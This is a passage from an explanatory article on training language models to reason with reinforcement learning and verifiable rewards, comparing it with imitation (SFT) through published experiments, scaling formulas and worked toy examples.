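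The test problems could also have been in the pretraining data, which runs to July 2024. DeepSeek removed any text that shared a sequence of ten words with a test question or its solution. This removed about six million texts in mathematics alone, but DeepSeek acknowledges that the filter misses paraphrases. The 2025 AIME is a better check because it took place after R1 was trained. R1 solved 75% of its problems, close to its 2024 score, so leaked solutions can't account for most of its ability.

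### Other base models

In DeepSeek's early runs, models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters didn't improve meaningfully on the AIME, and they began to repeat themselves as their chains of thought got longer. DeepSeek concluded that the method needs a large base model, but its own result with Qwen2-Math-7B suggests that size isn't the only factor.

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, tested this on ten open base models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. They trained each with GRPO on roughly 8,000 problems from GSM8K and MATH and rewarded only correct answers. All ten improved on average over six mathematics tests, but the AIME shows how much they differed. These are seven of the ten, with AIME scores averaged over 32 attempts:

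| Base model | Six-test average, before → after | AIME 2024, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 5.3% → 18.6% | 0.0% → 0.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6% → 22.0% | 0.2% → 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 11.3% → 29.2% | 0.0% → 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.3% → 55.2% | 0.3% → 15.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 37.2% → 59.5% | 8.6% → 24.0% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 27.6% → 49.6% | 0.5% → 13.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 45.9% → 61.9% | 4.5% → 27.2% |

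The first five models are about the same size, yet their final AIME scores range from 0.2% to 24.0%, so what a model learned in pretraining evidently matters a great deal. Zeng and colleagues point out that Alibaba used a lot of synthetic text to pretrain the Qwen2.5 models, which already followed instructions and checked their work before any reinforcement learning. Some of the improvement in the weaker models may also come from learning to stop after answering, which base models often failed to do. This can raise a score without any improvement in mathematics.

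Chains grew longer in nine of the ten models, but for different reasons. Zeng and colleagues used GPT-4o to label behaviours such as verification (checking a result) and backtracking (abandoning an approach). In Mistral Small 24B, these rose from nearly 0% to about 50% of responses. Verification also clearly increased in Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-Math 7B. The 7- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models changed little because they already behaved this way. Mistral 7B's longer chains were mostly incoherent text in mixed languages, and many were cut off at the length limit. Longer chains therefore aren't evidence of an "aha moment", though one can occur in models other than DeepSeek's.

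Training failed when problems were too hard for the model, as expected when groups contain no correct chains. A strict format reward, such as requiring the answer in a box, also hurt models that were poor at following instructions, because it discouraged them from trying different approaches.

Tang, Cao and colleagues at Renmin University of China and Ant Group (*Ring-Zero*, 2026) applied RLVR directly to a base model with a trillion parameters and to a related one with 104 billion, using only mathematics. After the first stage of reinforcement learning, the larger model scored 89.1% on the 2024 AIME and 84.2% on the 2026 AIME, against 71.2% and 65.3% for the smaller one. The larger model uses 63 billion parameters per token, compared with 7.4 billion for the smaller one, so it needs far more computation to produce each chain of thought.

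Stability was a problem at this scale. Developers usually generate chains with one program and update the model with another, and rounding differences give the same token slightly different probabilities in each. In tests on the smaller model, Tang and colleagues found that the gap in probabilities could grow until the reward collapsed. A KL penalty kept the gap under control in the first stage, although the ByteDance team had managed without one. Later stages raised the larger model's score on the 2026 AIME to 92.5%, below the 98.3% that the paper lists for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

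### Predicting the effect of more training

These runs leave open how much a developer would gain by continuing for longer. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tried to make this predictable. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on experiments, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model and mathematics problems. Every 100 steps they measured the average pass rate on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training, and they fitted the results with

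$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

$R_C$ is the pass rate after an amount of compute $C$, $R_0$ is the starting pass rate and $A$ is the ceiling the curve approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. If $B = 2$, training has produced 20% of the gain at half of $C_{\text{mid}}$, 50% at $C_{\text{mid}}$, 80% at twice $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 94% at four times $C_{\text{mid}}$. Doubling the compute therefore raises the pass rate a lot in the middle of a run but very little near the end.

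Khatri and colleagues tested the formula by fitting it to the early part of a run and comparing the prediction with the later results. In their longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000. They estimated from three repeated runs that the uncertainty in the ceiling was about 0.02.

The fits also distinguish changes that raise the ceiling from changes that only help the model reach it sooner. Computing the model's final layer with higher numerical precision, which reduces the rounding differences described above, raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing longer chains slowed early progress but also raised the ceiling. A larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Results were similar whether advantages were divided by the standard deviation of the group, by that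 of the whole batch, or not at all. The dispute over GRPO's division by the standard deviation may therefore matter less in long runs than theory suggests.

The size of these effects depends on the rest of the method. The team combined its best choices and then removed them one at a time. Removing the precision change made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model. The ceiling applies only to one model and one set of training problems, so it isn't a limit on reinforcement learning in general.

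It is also hard to locate a ceiling before a run gets close to it. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the plateau usually appears only late in training, beyond what most researchers can afford. It compares the S-shaped curve with a simpler formula in which the pass rate rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute:

$$R(C) = R_0 + B_{\text{lin}} \log(C/C_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference amount of compute and $B_{\text{lin}}$ is the slope. This formula has no ceiling, so with enough compute it predicts a pass rate above 100%. Both formulas still fitted the measured results almost perfectly, with an average $R^2$ above 0.99, because the S-shaped curve is nearly straight around its middle when plotted against $\log C$. In mathematics, predictions were reliable up to about twice the compute used for fitting, but they were less reliable in coding and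 planning. Khatri and colleagues' longest run also tested a forecast over a doubling of compute. Forecasts over a doubling have good support, but an estimated ceiling far beyond the data depends heavily on the choice of formula.

### How much of the compute goes to reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues estimate, based on GPU-hours, that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. That was a large increase for DeepSeek, which had used only 5,000 GPU-hours for all of DeepSeek-V3's post-training, about 0.2% of that model's total.

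Much less is publicly known about the leading American companies. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute from OpenAI's o1 to its successor o3, and a similar increase from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. They give no absolute amounts for any of the four models, so readers can't tell from these figures what share of o3's training was reinforcement learning.

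Research on small models suggests that the best share of compute to spend on reinforcement learning rises with the total budget. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fitted a formula to many combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning. The best share was about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters and about 28% for one with 680 million. DeepSeek-V3-Base is roughly a thousand times larger than the second model, so we can't conclude from these percentages that R1-Zero had too little reinforcement learning. Missing the best share slightly also makes little difference to performance.

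The share also depends on how developers count compute. *Thomson* (2026), the technical report on the Thomson 1 models, breaks down training compute by stage, using a method from the European Union's AI Act guidelines that accounts for how fully the chips are used. For the smaller model, utilisation was about 85% during continued pretraining, but only 35% and 56% in the two reinforcement learning stages, with wide margins of error. Each reinforcement learning stage also needed 32 extra GPUs to run a language model that scored the answers. A GPU-hour of reinforcement learning may therefore involve much less computation than a GPU-hour of pretraining. If the same was true at DeepSeek, R1-Zero's 3.75% of GPU-hours overstates its share of the computation.

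Developers are more open about the tasks they use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives mathematics and code generation as examples of where they apply RLVR, but some reports from the same year describe a wider range. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained separate expert models for areas including mathematics, coding, instruction following and agent tasks, which a model carries out over many steps. It trained each expert with SFT and then GRPO, using rewards designed for that expert's area. DeepSeek then combined the experts by distillation, training a single model to match their probabilities on text that the single model had written.

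The amount of reinforcement learning varies just as widely. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) describes SU-01, a 30-billion-parameter model that had only 200 steps of reinforcement learning. Each step used 128 problems with eight chains per problem, for a total of about 205,000 chains. That is 4% of R1-Zero's number, though each chain could be up to 160,000 tokens long. Before reinforcement learning, SU-01 was trained to imitate 338,000 worked examples, whereas R1-Zero was given none to imitate. The same paper describes a longer training sequence for Nemotron-Cascade 2, a model of the same size. It was trained on about 26.6 million SFT examples, then went through separate reinforcement learning stages for instruction following, long documents, coding and software engineering, among others.

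## How does the training objective differ from imitating human text?

The two kinds of training have closely related objectives. Imitation training minimises the cross-entropy, which is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the solutions $s$ in its training data:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{data}}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(s_t \mid q, s_{<t})\Big].$$

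Reinforcement learning maximises the average reward of chains $o$ that the model writes itself:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(o)\big].$$

### Two weighted sums

For imitation, the direction that improves the objective is

$$-\nabla \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{data}}\Big[1 \cdot \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(s_t \mid q, s_{<t})\Big],$$

and for reinforcement learning it is the policy gradient, with a baseline $b$ such as GRPO's group average:

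$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[(R(o) - b) \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})\Big].$$

The gradients of both objectives are weighted sums of $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$, the direction that makes a given piece of text more probable. They differ in which text they use and how they weight it.

| | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the text | Someone else, before training | The model, during training |
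| Weight on each text | Always 1 | Reward minus baseline |
| Can the weight be negative? | No | Yes, for below-average chains |

Negative weights let training act on a particular mistake. If the model drops the factor of 4 in the AIME problem and answers 100, reinforcement learning can directly lower the probability of that chain of reasoning, whereas imitation can lower it only by raising the probability of something else. But a negative weight doesn't show what the model should have written. The probability it removes goes to the alternatives, roughly in proportion to how likely they already were.

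Rewarding correct answers also differs from imitation in that the model writes its own training text, so it often encounters its own mistakes and has to continue from them. A model that imitates Technodoggo's solution gets no practice at continuing after dropping the factor of 4, because Technodoggo never dropped it.

### Choosing between three methods

Suppose people solve a certain kind of problem by one of three methods. They use method A 70% of the time, B 25% and C 5%. A gives the right answer 40% of the time, B 60% and C 95%. The model's only decision is which method to use, and after that chance determines whether the answer is right. Different kinds of training then lead to very different models:

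| Training | Uses A | Uses B | Uses C | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect imitation | 70% | 25% | 5% | 47.8% |
| One round of imitating only correct chains | 59% | 31% | 10% | 51.8% |
| Reward with a KL penalty, $\beta = 0.1$ | 5% | 12% | 83% | 88.0% |
| Reward alone | 0% | 0% | 100% | 95.0% |

Imitation leads the model to use each method as often as humans do, because those shares minimize the cross-entropy. A model that never used C would give zero probability to 5% of the human solutions, which would make the cross-entropy infinite, because it includes the negative logarithm of that probability. So imitation spreads probability over everything in the data, good or bad. The expected reward, by contrast, is an average of the three success rates, weighted by how often the model uses each method, so it is highest when the model always uses the most successful one.

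The size of each push shows how training gets there. Let $h_k$ be the human share of method $k$, $\pi_k$ the model's share and $p_k$ the success rate. Suppose the model stores a score for each method and turns the scores into probabilities in the usual way, with a softmax. The gradient with respect to the score of method $k$ is then

$$h_k - \pi_k \ \text{ for imitation, and } \ \pi_k\,(p_k - J) \ \text{ for reward.}$$

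The imitation push vanishes once the model matches the human shares. The reward push depends on how a method's success rate compares with the model's current average, $J$. Starting from the human shares, the reward push is −0.054 for A, +0.031 for B and +0.024 for C. B gets a bigger push than C at first, although C is far better, because the model uses B five times as often. Once the average passes 60%, B's push turns negative and only C's share keeps growing.

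That is the average behaviour, but a small sample can differ from it considerably. A group of eight chains has a 66% chance of containing no example of C, in which case the update can't reinforce C.

The model that uses C 83% of the time is better at solving problems than the human-like model but worse at imitating people. Encoding which method a person used takes 3.84 bits on average with this model, compared with 1.08 bits, the lowest possible average, with the human-like model. Someone who measured only the cross-entropy would therefore conclude that training had damaged the better solver.

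Reward does less to determine which approach a model learns when several are equally good. Both published solutions to the AIME problem reach 25, so any mixture of the two earns the maximum reward. Training can still favour one of them, because the push on each approach is proportional to its current share. If one correct approach has a 60% share, another has 10% and a wrong one has 30%, the first gets a push of +0.18 and the second only +0.03. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the loss of variety to the expected-reward objective, and proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome. The model would then choose outcomes in proportion to their rewards. If we treat the three methods as outcomes, with their success rates as rewards, the model would use C 49% of the time, and keeping that much variety would lower its accuracy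 by 22 points, to 73%.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

Many developers add a KL penalty, which keeps the model near its starting policy $\pi_0$. For one problem, the objective becomes

$$\sum_o \pi(o) R(o) - \beta \sum_o \pi(o) \log \frac{\pi(o)}{\pi_0(o)}.$$

This problem has an exact solution, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for the condition that the probabilities add up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(o)$ to zero gives

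$$R(o) - \beta\Big(\log \frac{\pi(o)}{\pi_0(o)} + 1\Big) + \lambda = 0.$$

Solving for $\pi(o)$, and collecting everything that doesn't depend on $o$ into a constant $Z$, gives

$$\pi^*(o) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(o)\, e^{R(o)/\beta}.$$

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) has a shorter proof that this is the only optimum. Written in terms of $\pi^*$, the objective is $\beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$.

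$R$ is each method's success rate, because the model controls nothing after choosing a method. With $\beta = 0.1$, the exponential factors are $e^4 = 55$ for A, $e^6 = 403$ for B and $e^{9.5} = 13{,}360$ for C. Multiplying them by the starting shares gives 38, 101 and 668, so C's share rises to 668 out of 807, or 83%. With $\beta = 1$, the factors are only 1.5, 1.8 and 2.6, and the model would score 50%, hardly better than imitation.

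The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to work on control theory in the 2000s, and notes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets it as an update of beliefs in which the starting model is the prior and the exponential of the reward is the evidence.

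If the starting model never uses C, no reward can give C any probability, just as no evidence can raise a Bayesian prior of zero. A very small starting share is nearly as bad. If C started at 0.05% instead of 5%, with B making up the difference, the optimum at $\beta = 0.1$ would use C only 4% of the time and score 57%. A smaller $\beta$ would help in principle, because as $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimum concentrates on the highest-reward responses among those the starting model gives any probability (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). In practice, the model would still have to sample C before it could learn anything about it.

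A real model also chooses the steps that follow the method, and the verifier scores each whole chain as 1 or 0. With a KL penalty, the optimum multiplies the probability of every correct chain by the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$, so correct chains keep the proportions they had in the starting model. In theory, training therefore removes mistakes without reducing the variety of correct chains.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that training often won't reach the ideal distribution, because a neural network may not be able to represent it. If the network can only approximate it, a small $\beta$ makes accuracy count for far more than variety. At $\beta = 0.1$, ten more points of accuracy offset one unit of KL divergence. At R1-Zero's setting of 0.001, they would offset 100 units on the same scale. The paper makes the qualitative prediction that a model that writes one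 correct solution over and over can then score higher than a varied model that sometimes makes mistakes.

If training reaches the optimum and the developer then makes the result the new reference model $\pi_0$, the next optimum includes another factor of $e^{R/\beta}$. Ten such rounds at $\beta = 1$ therefore reach the same optimum as one round at $\beta = 0.1$. DeepSeek replaced R1-Zero's reference model every 400 steps, so the penalty probably limited how fast the model moved more than how far it could go.

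### Methods in between

Some methods combine the model's own text with the imitation objective. STaR and rejection sampling both imitate only the correct chains among those a model has sampled, so every correct chain has a weight of 1 and every wrong one a weight of 0. In the example, one round multiplies each method's share by its success rate and divides by the average:

$$\pi_k' = \frac{\pi_k\, p_k}{J}.$$

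Method A's share falls from 70% to 59%, because 47.75% of all chains are correct and 28% are both correct and from A. The gain in accuracy equals the variance of the success rates divided by their average, which is 4 points here. If the three methods had the same success rate, filtering would not improve accuracy.

The gain is small because a correct answer is weak evidence of a good method. More than half of the correct chains still come from A, the worst method. But if the model samples new chains after each round, the gains compound. The score reaches about 88% after seven rounds, as high as the KL-penalised optimum, and approaches 95% with further rounds. Repeated filtering and reinforcement learning therefore lead to the same result in this example. They also start in the same direction, because the first update on freshly filtered chains is proportional to the policy gradient with rewards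 of 1 and 0 and no baseline. They diverge when fine-tuning continues on old chains or when reinforcement learning uses negative weights.

STaR can also produce training examples from problems the model fails to solve. It gives the model the correct answer as a hint, prompts it for reasoning that leads there, and then trains it on that reasoning as if the model had written it without the hint. This may teach the model to argue backwards from the answer.

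Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher model's text instead of human text. If the teacher uses C 83% of the time, a student that copies it will score 88% without a verifier or reward of its own. The student benefits indirectly from the reinforcement learning used to train the teacher. DeepSeek's merging of its expert models for V4 is closer to reinforcement learning, because the student generates the text it is trained on.

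Other methods reward reasoning that helps the model predict human text. *Reasoning Through Chess* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2025) describes Quiet-STaR, a successor to STaR, as applying a policy-gradient update to tokens that the intermediate reasoning influences. The model writes a short thought in the middle of a document, and the thought earns a reward if it makes the human text that follows more probable. Reinforcement Pre-Training, a later method, has the model reason before guessing the next token and rewards a correct guess.

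These methods don't need problems with known answers, because any document supplies the targets. The model generates its own reasoning, but the aim is still to predict what people wrote. If a forum page gives the answer 100 to the AIME problem, a chain of reasoning that predicts 100 is rewarded. A reward based on the probability of the text favours predicting A, B and C at the rates people use them, whereas a pass/fail reward for guessing the method is highest when the model always guesses A.

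### How much information a chain provides

Imitation provides a target at every token, while an outcome reward provides one result per chain. If a chain succeeds with probability $p$, learning the result gives on average

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. This is at most 1 bit, when $p$ is one half. At a success rate of 1 in 16, a success is surprising and carries 4 bits, but each of the much more common failures carries only 0.09, so the average is 0.34 bits.

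The philosopher Toby Ord compared how much information a model gets from reinforcement learning and from pretraining in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but most tokens are fairly predictable, and he estimates that a model gets about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. A pass/fail reward for a chain of more than 10,000 tokens gives less than 1 bit in total. For tasks that take a million tokens, each token of reinforcement learning provides about a millionth as much information as a token of pretraining.

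The gap is also large over a whole training run. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that R1-Zero's 5.3 million chains provided 5.3 million bits of information, or about two thirds of a megabyte. At Ord's 3 bits per token, the 14.8 trillion tokens of DeepSeek's pretraining provided about 44 trillion bits.

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and early member of OpenAI, made the best-known complaint about this in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He described a model that makes 100 attempts at a mathematics problem, of which three succeed. Training then reinforces every token of those three attempts, including any wrong turns. He called this "sucking supervision through a straw". By the formula above, the 100 results carry about 19 bits in total. Karpathy argued that a human would review the solution and work out which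 parts had gone well.

Karpathy complains that reinforcement learning provides little information and gives every token equal credit, and the replies mostly address the first complaint. The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning often brings large gains within a few hundred steps and sometimes within ten. It explains that the few bits are all about the task, while most of the bits in pretraining concern other things, such as which synonym a writer chose, and are noise for solving problems. Ord acknowledges this too, noting that the exact wording of a hasty online comment matters very little, while success or failure at a task is nearly always relevant.

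The example of the three methods partly supports this reply. Specifying which of the three is best takes only 1.6 bits, so a pass/fail reward doesn't need to carry much information. But training needs many chains to identify the best method, since C appears once in 20 attempts and even A succeeds only 40% of the time. The bit count limits how much information the verifier can provide, but it doesn't measure how much the model improves.

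*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a model imitates a solution, nothing marks which features of the solution matter, so the model has to learn its wording along with its logic. When the model is rewarded for correct answers instead, the irrelevant features cancel out over many chains of reasoning. This averaging also partly answers Karpathy's second point, because it makes harmful wrong turns less likely, though not the ones that the model reliably corrects.

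If reinforcement learning transmits little information, a small change to the model should be enough to store it. Thinking Machines tested this with LoRA, a technique that freezes the model and trains a small add-on. In one experiment on MATH, about 10,000 problems with 32 chains each provided at most 320,000 bits of information. The smallest standard add-on for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 3 million parameters, and training it alone worked as well as training the full model. In supervised fine-tuning on large datasets, small add-ons ran out of capacity and did worse than full training.

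Morris and colleagues trained 13 parameters, or 26 bytes, of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. GRPO raised its GSM8K score from 76% to 91%, while SFT reached only 83%. With 120 parameters, GRPO reached 95% and SFT 84%. The researchers acknowledge that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining, which would leave little to learn. SFT was also at a disadvantage because it trained the model to copy solutions it hadn't written. Even so, 26 bytes can't hold much mathematics, so most of what the model needed must already have been in the model.

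The blog post similarly concludes that reinforcement learning can make changes that require few bits of information but can't teach a language from scratch. Developers therefore first use further imitation training to bring a model close to the desired behaviour. The post gives no measurements to support its claim that repeatedly fine-tuning a model on its own successful chains works worse than reinforcement learning, so that claim is less convincing. Ord worries about breadth, because he expects reinforcement learning to produce great skill in the areas developers train on and fewer unexpected abilities elsewhere.

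Karpathy doesn't want to go back to imitation either. In the same interview, he said that everything before reinforcement learning was much worse, and that a model trained with rewards can discover solutions that humans might never come up with.

### Is imitation capped at human level?

*DeepSeek-R1* claims that training a model to replicate human reasoning leaves its performance "inherently capped by the human-provided exemplars" and prevents it from exploring better, less human ways to reason. DeepSeek gave this as a reason for skipping supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in R1-Zero.

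The example supports part of the claim. A perfect imitator scores 47.8%, which is the human average and half the success rate of the people who use C. More human text of the same kind wouldn't raise this score, because it would contain the same proportions of A, B and C.

But in *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model only to predict the moves in transcripts of chess games, and it sometimes played better than every player in the transcripts. They attribute this to low-temperature sampling and support the explanation with a proof and experiments. Sampling at temperature $T$ means raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling, so a low temperature makes likely choices even more likely.

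Suppose players in some position find the best move 60% of the time and otherwise make one of eight different mistakes, each 5% of the time. At temperature $T = 1$, a model trained to imitate them also finds the best move 60% of the time. At $T = 0.5$ it does so 95% of the time, and as $T$ approaches zero it always does. Because the players don't all make the same mistakes, the model can be more reliable than any of them.

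This works only if the best choice is also the most common one. Of the three methods, A is the most common but also the worst, so a low temperature would make the imitator use A every time and lower its score from 47.8% to 40%. Voting on the final answers could still help, since about 48% of the attempts agree on the right answer and the wrong answers may be spread over many values. The chess result therefore shows that imitation is not strictly limited to human performance, but it doesn't show that imitation can correct errors most people share.

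Predicting a text can also be harder than writing it. For example, someone can multiply two large primes and publish the product followed by its factors. A model would have to factorise the product to predict the factors, which the writer never had to do. So the objective does not limit a model to human ability, although a model may fail to learn such hard predictions when easier ones make up most of the data.

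The cap is better understood as a tendency. Ord expects models that learn from human text to slow down as they reach the top of the human range and run out of better techniques to copy. He contrasts them with DeepMind's Atari and Go systems, which used reinforcement learning and passed human level without slowing down.

However, a model can exceed human performance with human reasoning. The reward-maximising model in the example gets 95% of its answers right, twice the human average, with a method people already use. To do better than 95%, it would need a fourth method, which a reward can reinforce only after the model has written a chain that uses it.

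## What happens when the same model is trained both ways?

Researchers have compared imitation with reinforcement learning by training copies of the same model each way and giving them the same tests. In most of these experiments, the imitation copy learned from text produced by a solver program or another language model, not by people. The results are therefore better evidence about SFT as developers now practise it than about learning from human writing.

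### Changed rules and unfamiliar images

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a Meta model that reads text and images, on two tasks. In the first, a card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards into a formula that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the second, the model had to follow a route through city streets, giving compass directions such as "north" in training and relative ones such as "left" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule.

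Both copies started from a checkpoint that had already been through some SFT. One was then trained with more SFT on perfect expert answers, such as a finished formula, and the other with reinforcement learning using PPO, with the same amount of compute. The researchers also changed the images, from black cards to red ones and from routes in New York to routes in nine cities around the world.

| Test | Shared start | More SFT | Reinforcement learning |
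|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation from text, new directions | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation from images, new directions | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Cards as images, new colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation from images, new cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

The rows for new directions show the share of individual steps that were correct. The last row is consistent with 3, 2 and 14 completed routes out of 18. In the card game with new values, reinforcement learning improved the model by only about three points, so most of the gap between the two methods comes from SFT making the model worse.

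The two copies differed in more than their training objective. During reinforcement learning, the model could try again after a message from the verifier, while each SFT example contained a single perfect answer. Reinforcement learning gained only 0.5 points on the new card values when the model had one attempt, compared with 6.0 points when it had ten. Chu and colleagues then tried SFT on attempts that included mistakes and verifier messages. The model still got worse under the new rule, and they concluded that SFT itself was the cause.

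Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the collapse but attributed it to the training prompts. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained a model to answer Sokoban puzzles with "up", "down", "left" or "right", then told it to use the numbers 1 to 4 instead. When they scored its answers by the old words, it did almost as well as on the original task. The model could still solve the puzzle, but it had learned to ignore the instructions because they never changed during training.

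Lin and colleagues therefore used random words for the four directions in each Sokoban example and varied the values of the face cards. Accuracy on unseen instructions rose sharply. SFT on answers alone still did badly on harder problems, such as bigger grids or five cards, but adding chains of thought helped. With both varied instructions and chains of thought, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on their tests.

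However, the chains came from a Qwen3-8B model that had already been trained with reinforcement learning on the same tasks, so the SFT model was imitating the results of reinforcement learning. The SFT model also needed training on many rules, whereas Chu and colleagues' reinforcement learning model improved on a new rule after training on only one. SFT can evidently generalise, but it seems more sensitive than reinforcement learning to repetitive training data.

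### New combinations of familiar steps

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, tested whether a model can recombine steps it has learned. They used 24 functions that transform short strings and can be nested, as in $f_3(f_2(f_1(x)))$. The prompt names the functions without defining them, so the model has to learn what each one does during training. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first with SFT on sampled chains that had correct answers, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded the correct final string.

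| Problem | After SFT | After SFT and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Two functions, familiar combination | 91% | 99% |
| Three functions, familiar combination | 83% | 98% |
| Two functions, new combination | 30% | 67% |
| Three functions, new combination | 22% | 55% |

On new combinations of three functions, the SFT model kept about a quarter of its accuracy, and the reinforcement learning model kept more than half. But the reinforcement learning model had all of the SFT model's training plus an extra stage, and no copy of the SFT model received an equal amount of extra SFT. The experiment therefore measures what reinforcement learning adds to imitation, without testing how well it would work as a replacement.

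Kong and colleagues argue that an example solution shows each step only in its usual context, so the model can't learn which parts are reusable. The model's own attempts vary more, and the reward reinforces the variations that help. But it can't reinforce a step that never appears in those attempts, so the model has to learn the parts through SFT first. When the researchers left four functions out of the SFT data, final accuracy on new three-function combinations fell from 55% to 36%, even though reinforcement learning still covered those functions.

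Practising the functions separately was not enough either. The SFT model scored 4.8% on new problems with four functions. Reinforcement learning on single functions raised this to 14.8%, compared with 42.6% for reinforcement learning on three-function problems.

### Equal amounts of data

Reinforcement learning usually trains on several chains per problem and SFT on only one, so the comparison may favour reinforcement learning. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, using Qwen2.5-7B and the ByteDance team's mathematics problems. GRPO, with eight chains per problem, raised the average mathematics score from 42.7 to 50.9 and the average on twelve reasoning tests outside mathematics from 33.8 to 43.8.

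SFT on one correct chain per problem roughly matched the GRPO model on mathematics but did worse on other subjects, and the results depended heavily on which model produced the chains. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the base model scored 9.2% and the GRPO model 45.7%. SFT on chains from the GRPO model gave 19.4%, while SFT on chains from the larger Qwen3-14B gave 1.1%. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so 1.1% is far below what guessing would score. The model probably failed to put its answers in a form the test program could read, so some of the apparent loss of reasoning ability may be a formatting problem.

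Hou and colleagues then gave SFT as many correct chains as GRPO had produced, about 39,000, and the gap nearly closed. Adding about 98,000 chains with wrong answers, to match GRPO's total, closed it completely. These chains may have helped because many contain good intermediate steps. SFT on a mixture of 90% chains from the GRPO model and 10% from Qwen3-14B did better than GRPO.

The researchers attribute the benefit of more data to the rare methods it includes. They had another model label the methods in the chains and found 138, most uncommon. Larger training sets covered more of the uncommon methods, which helped the trained model solve more of the test questions.

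Most of the chains in the best mixture came from a model that had already been trained with reinforcement learning. SFT could therefore pass on the broader ability that GRPO had produced, but this experiment doesn't show that SFT alone could have produced it.

### Imitating a stronger model

In DeepSeek's R1 paper, imitation clearly outperformed reinforcement learning when each was used to train a copy of Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek trained one copy with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. It trained the other only with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), on the same roughly 800,000 examples it used for R1.

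| Test | Reinforcement learning | Imitating R1's chains |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

Better algorithms have not closed the gap, since even FIPO reached only 56% on the same AIME with this base model.

A larger, stronger model's chains of thought can contain methods that the smaller model could carry out but would hardly ever try, so reinforcement learning would rarely reward them. SFT on those chains raises the probability of every token in these methods, so the smaller model doesn't have to find them by sampling.

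The result is evidence for imitating R1, but not for imitating people, because R1's reasoning chains owe much of their quality to reinforcement learning. The comparison also leaves out the cost of training R1. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is the more economical way to improve small models, but that going beyond the best existing models may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

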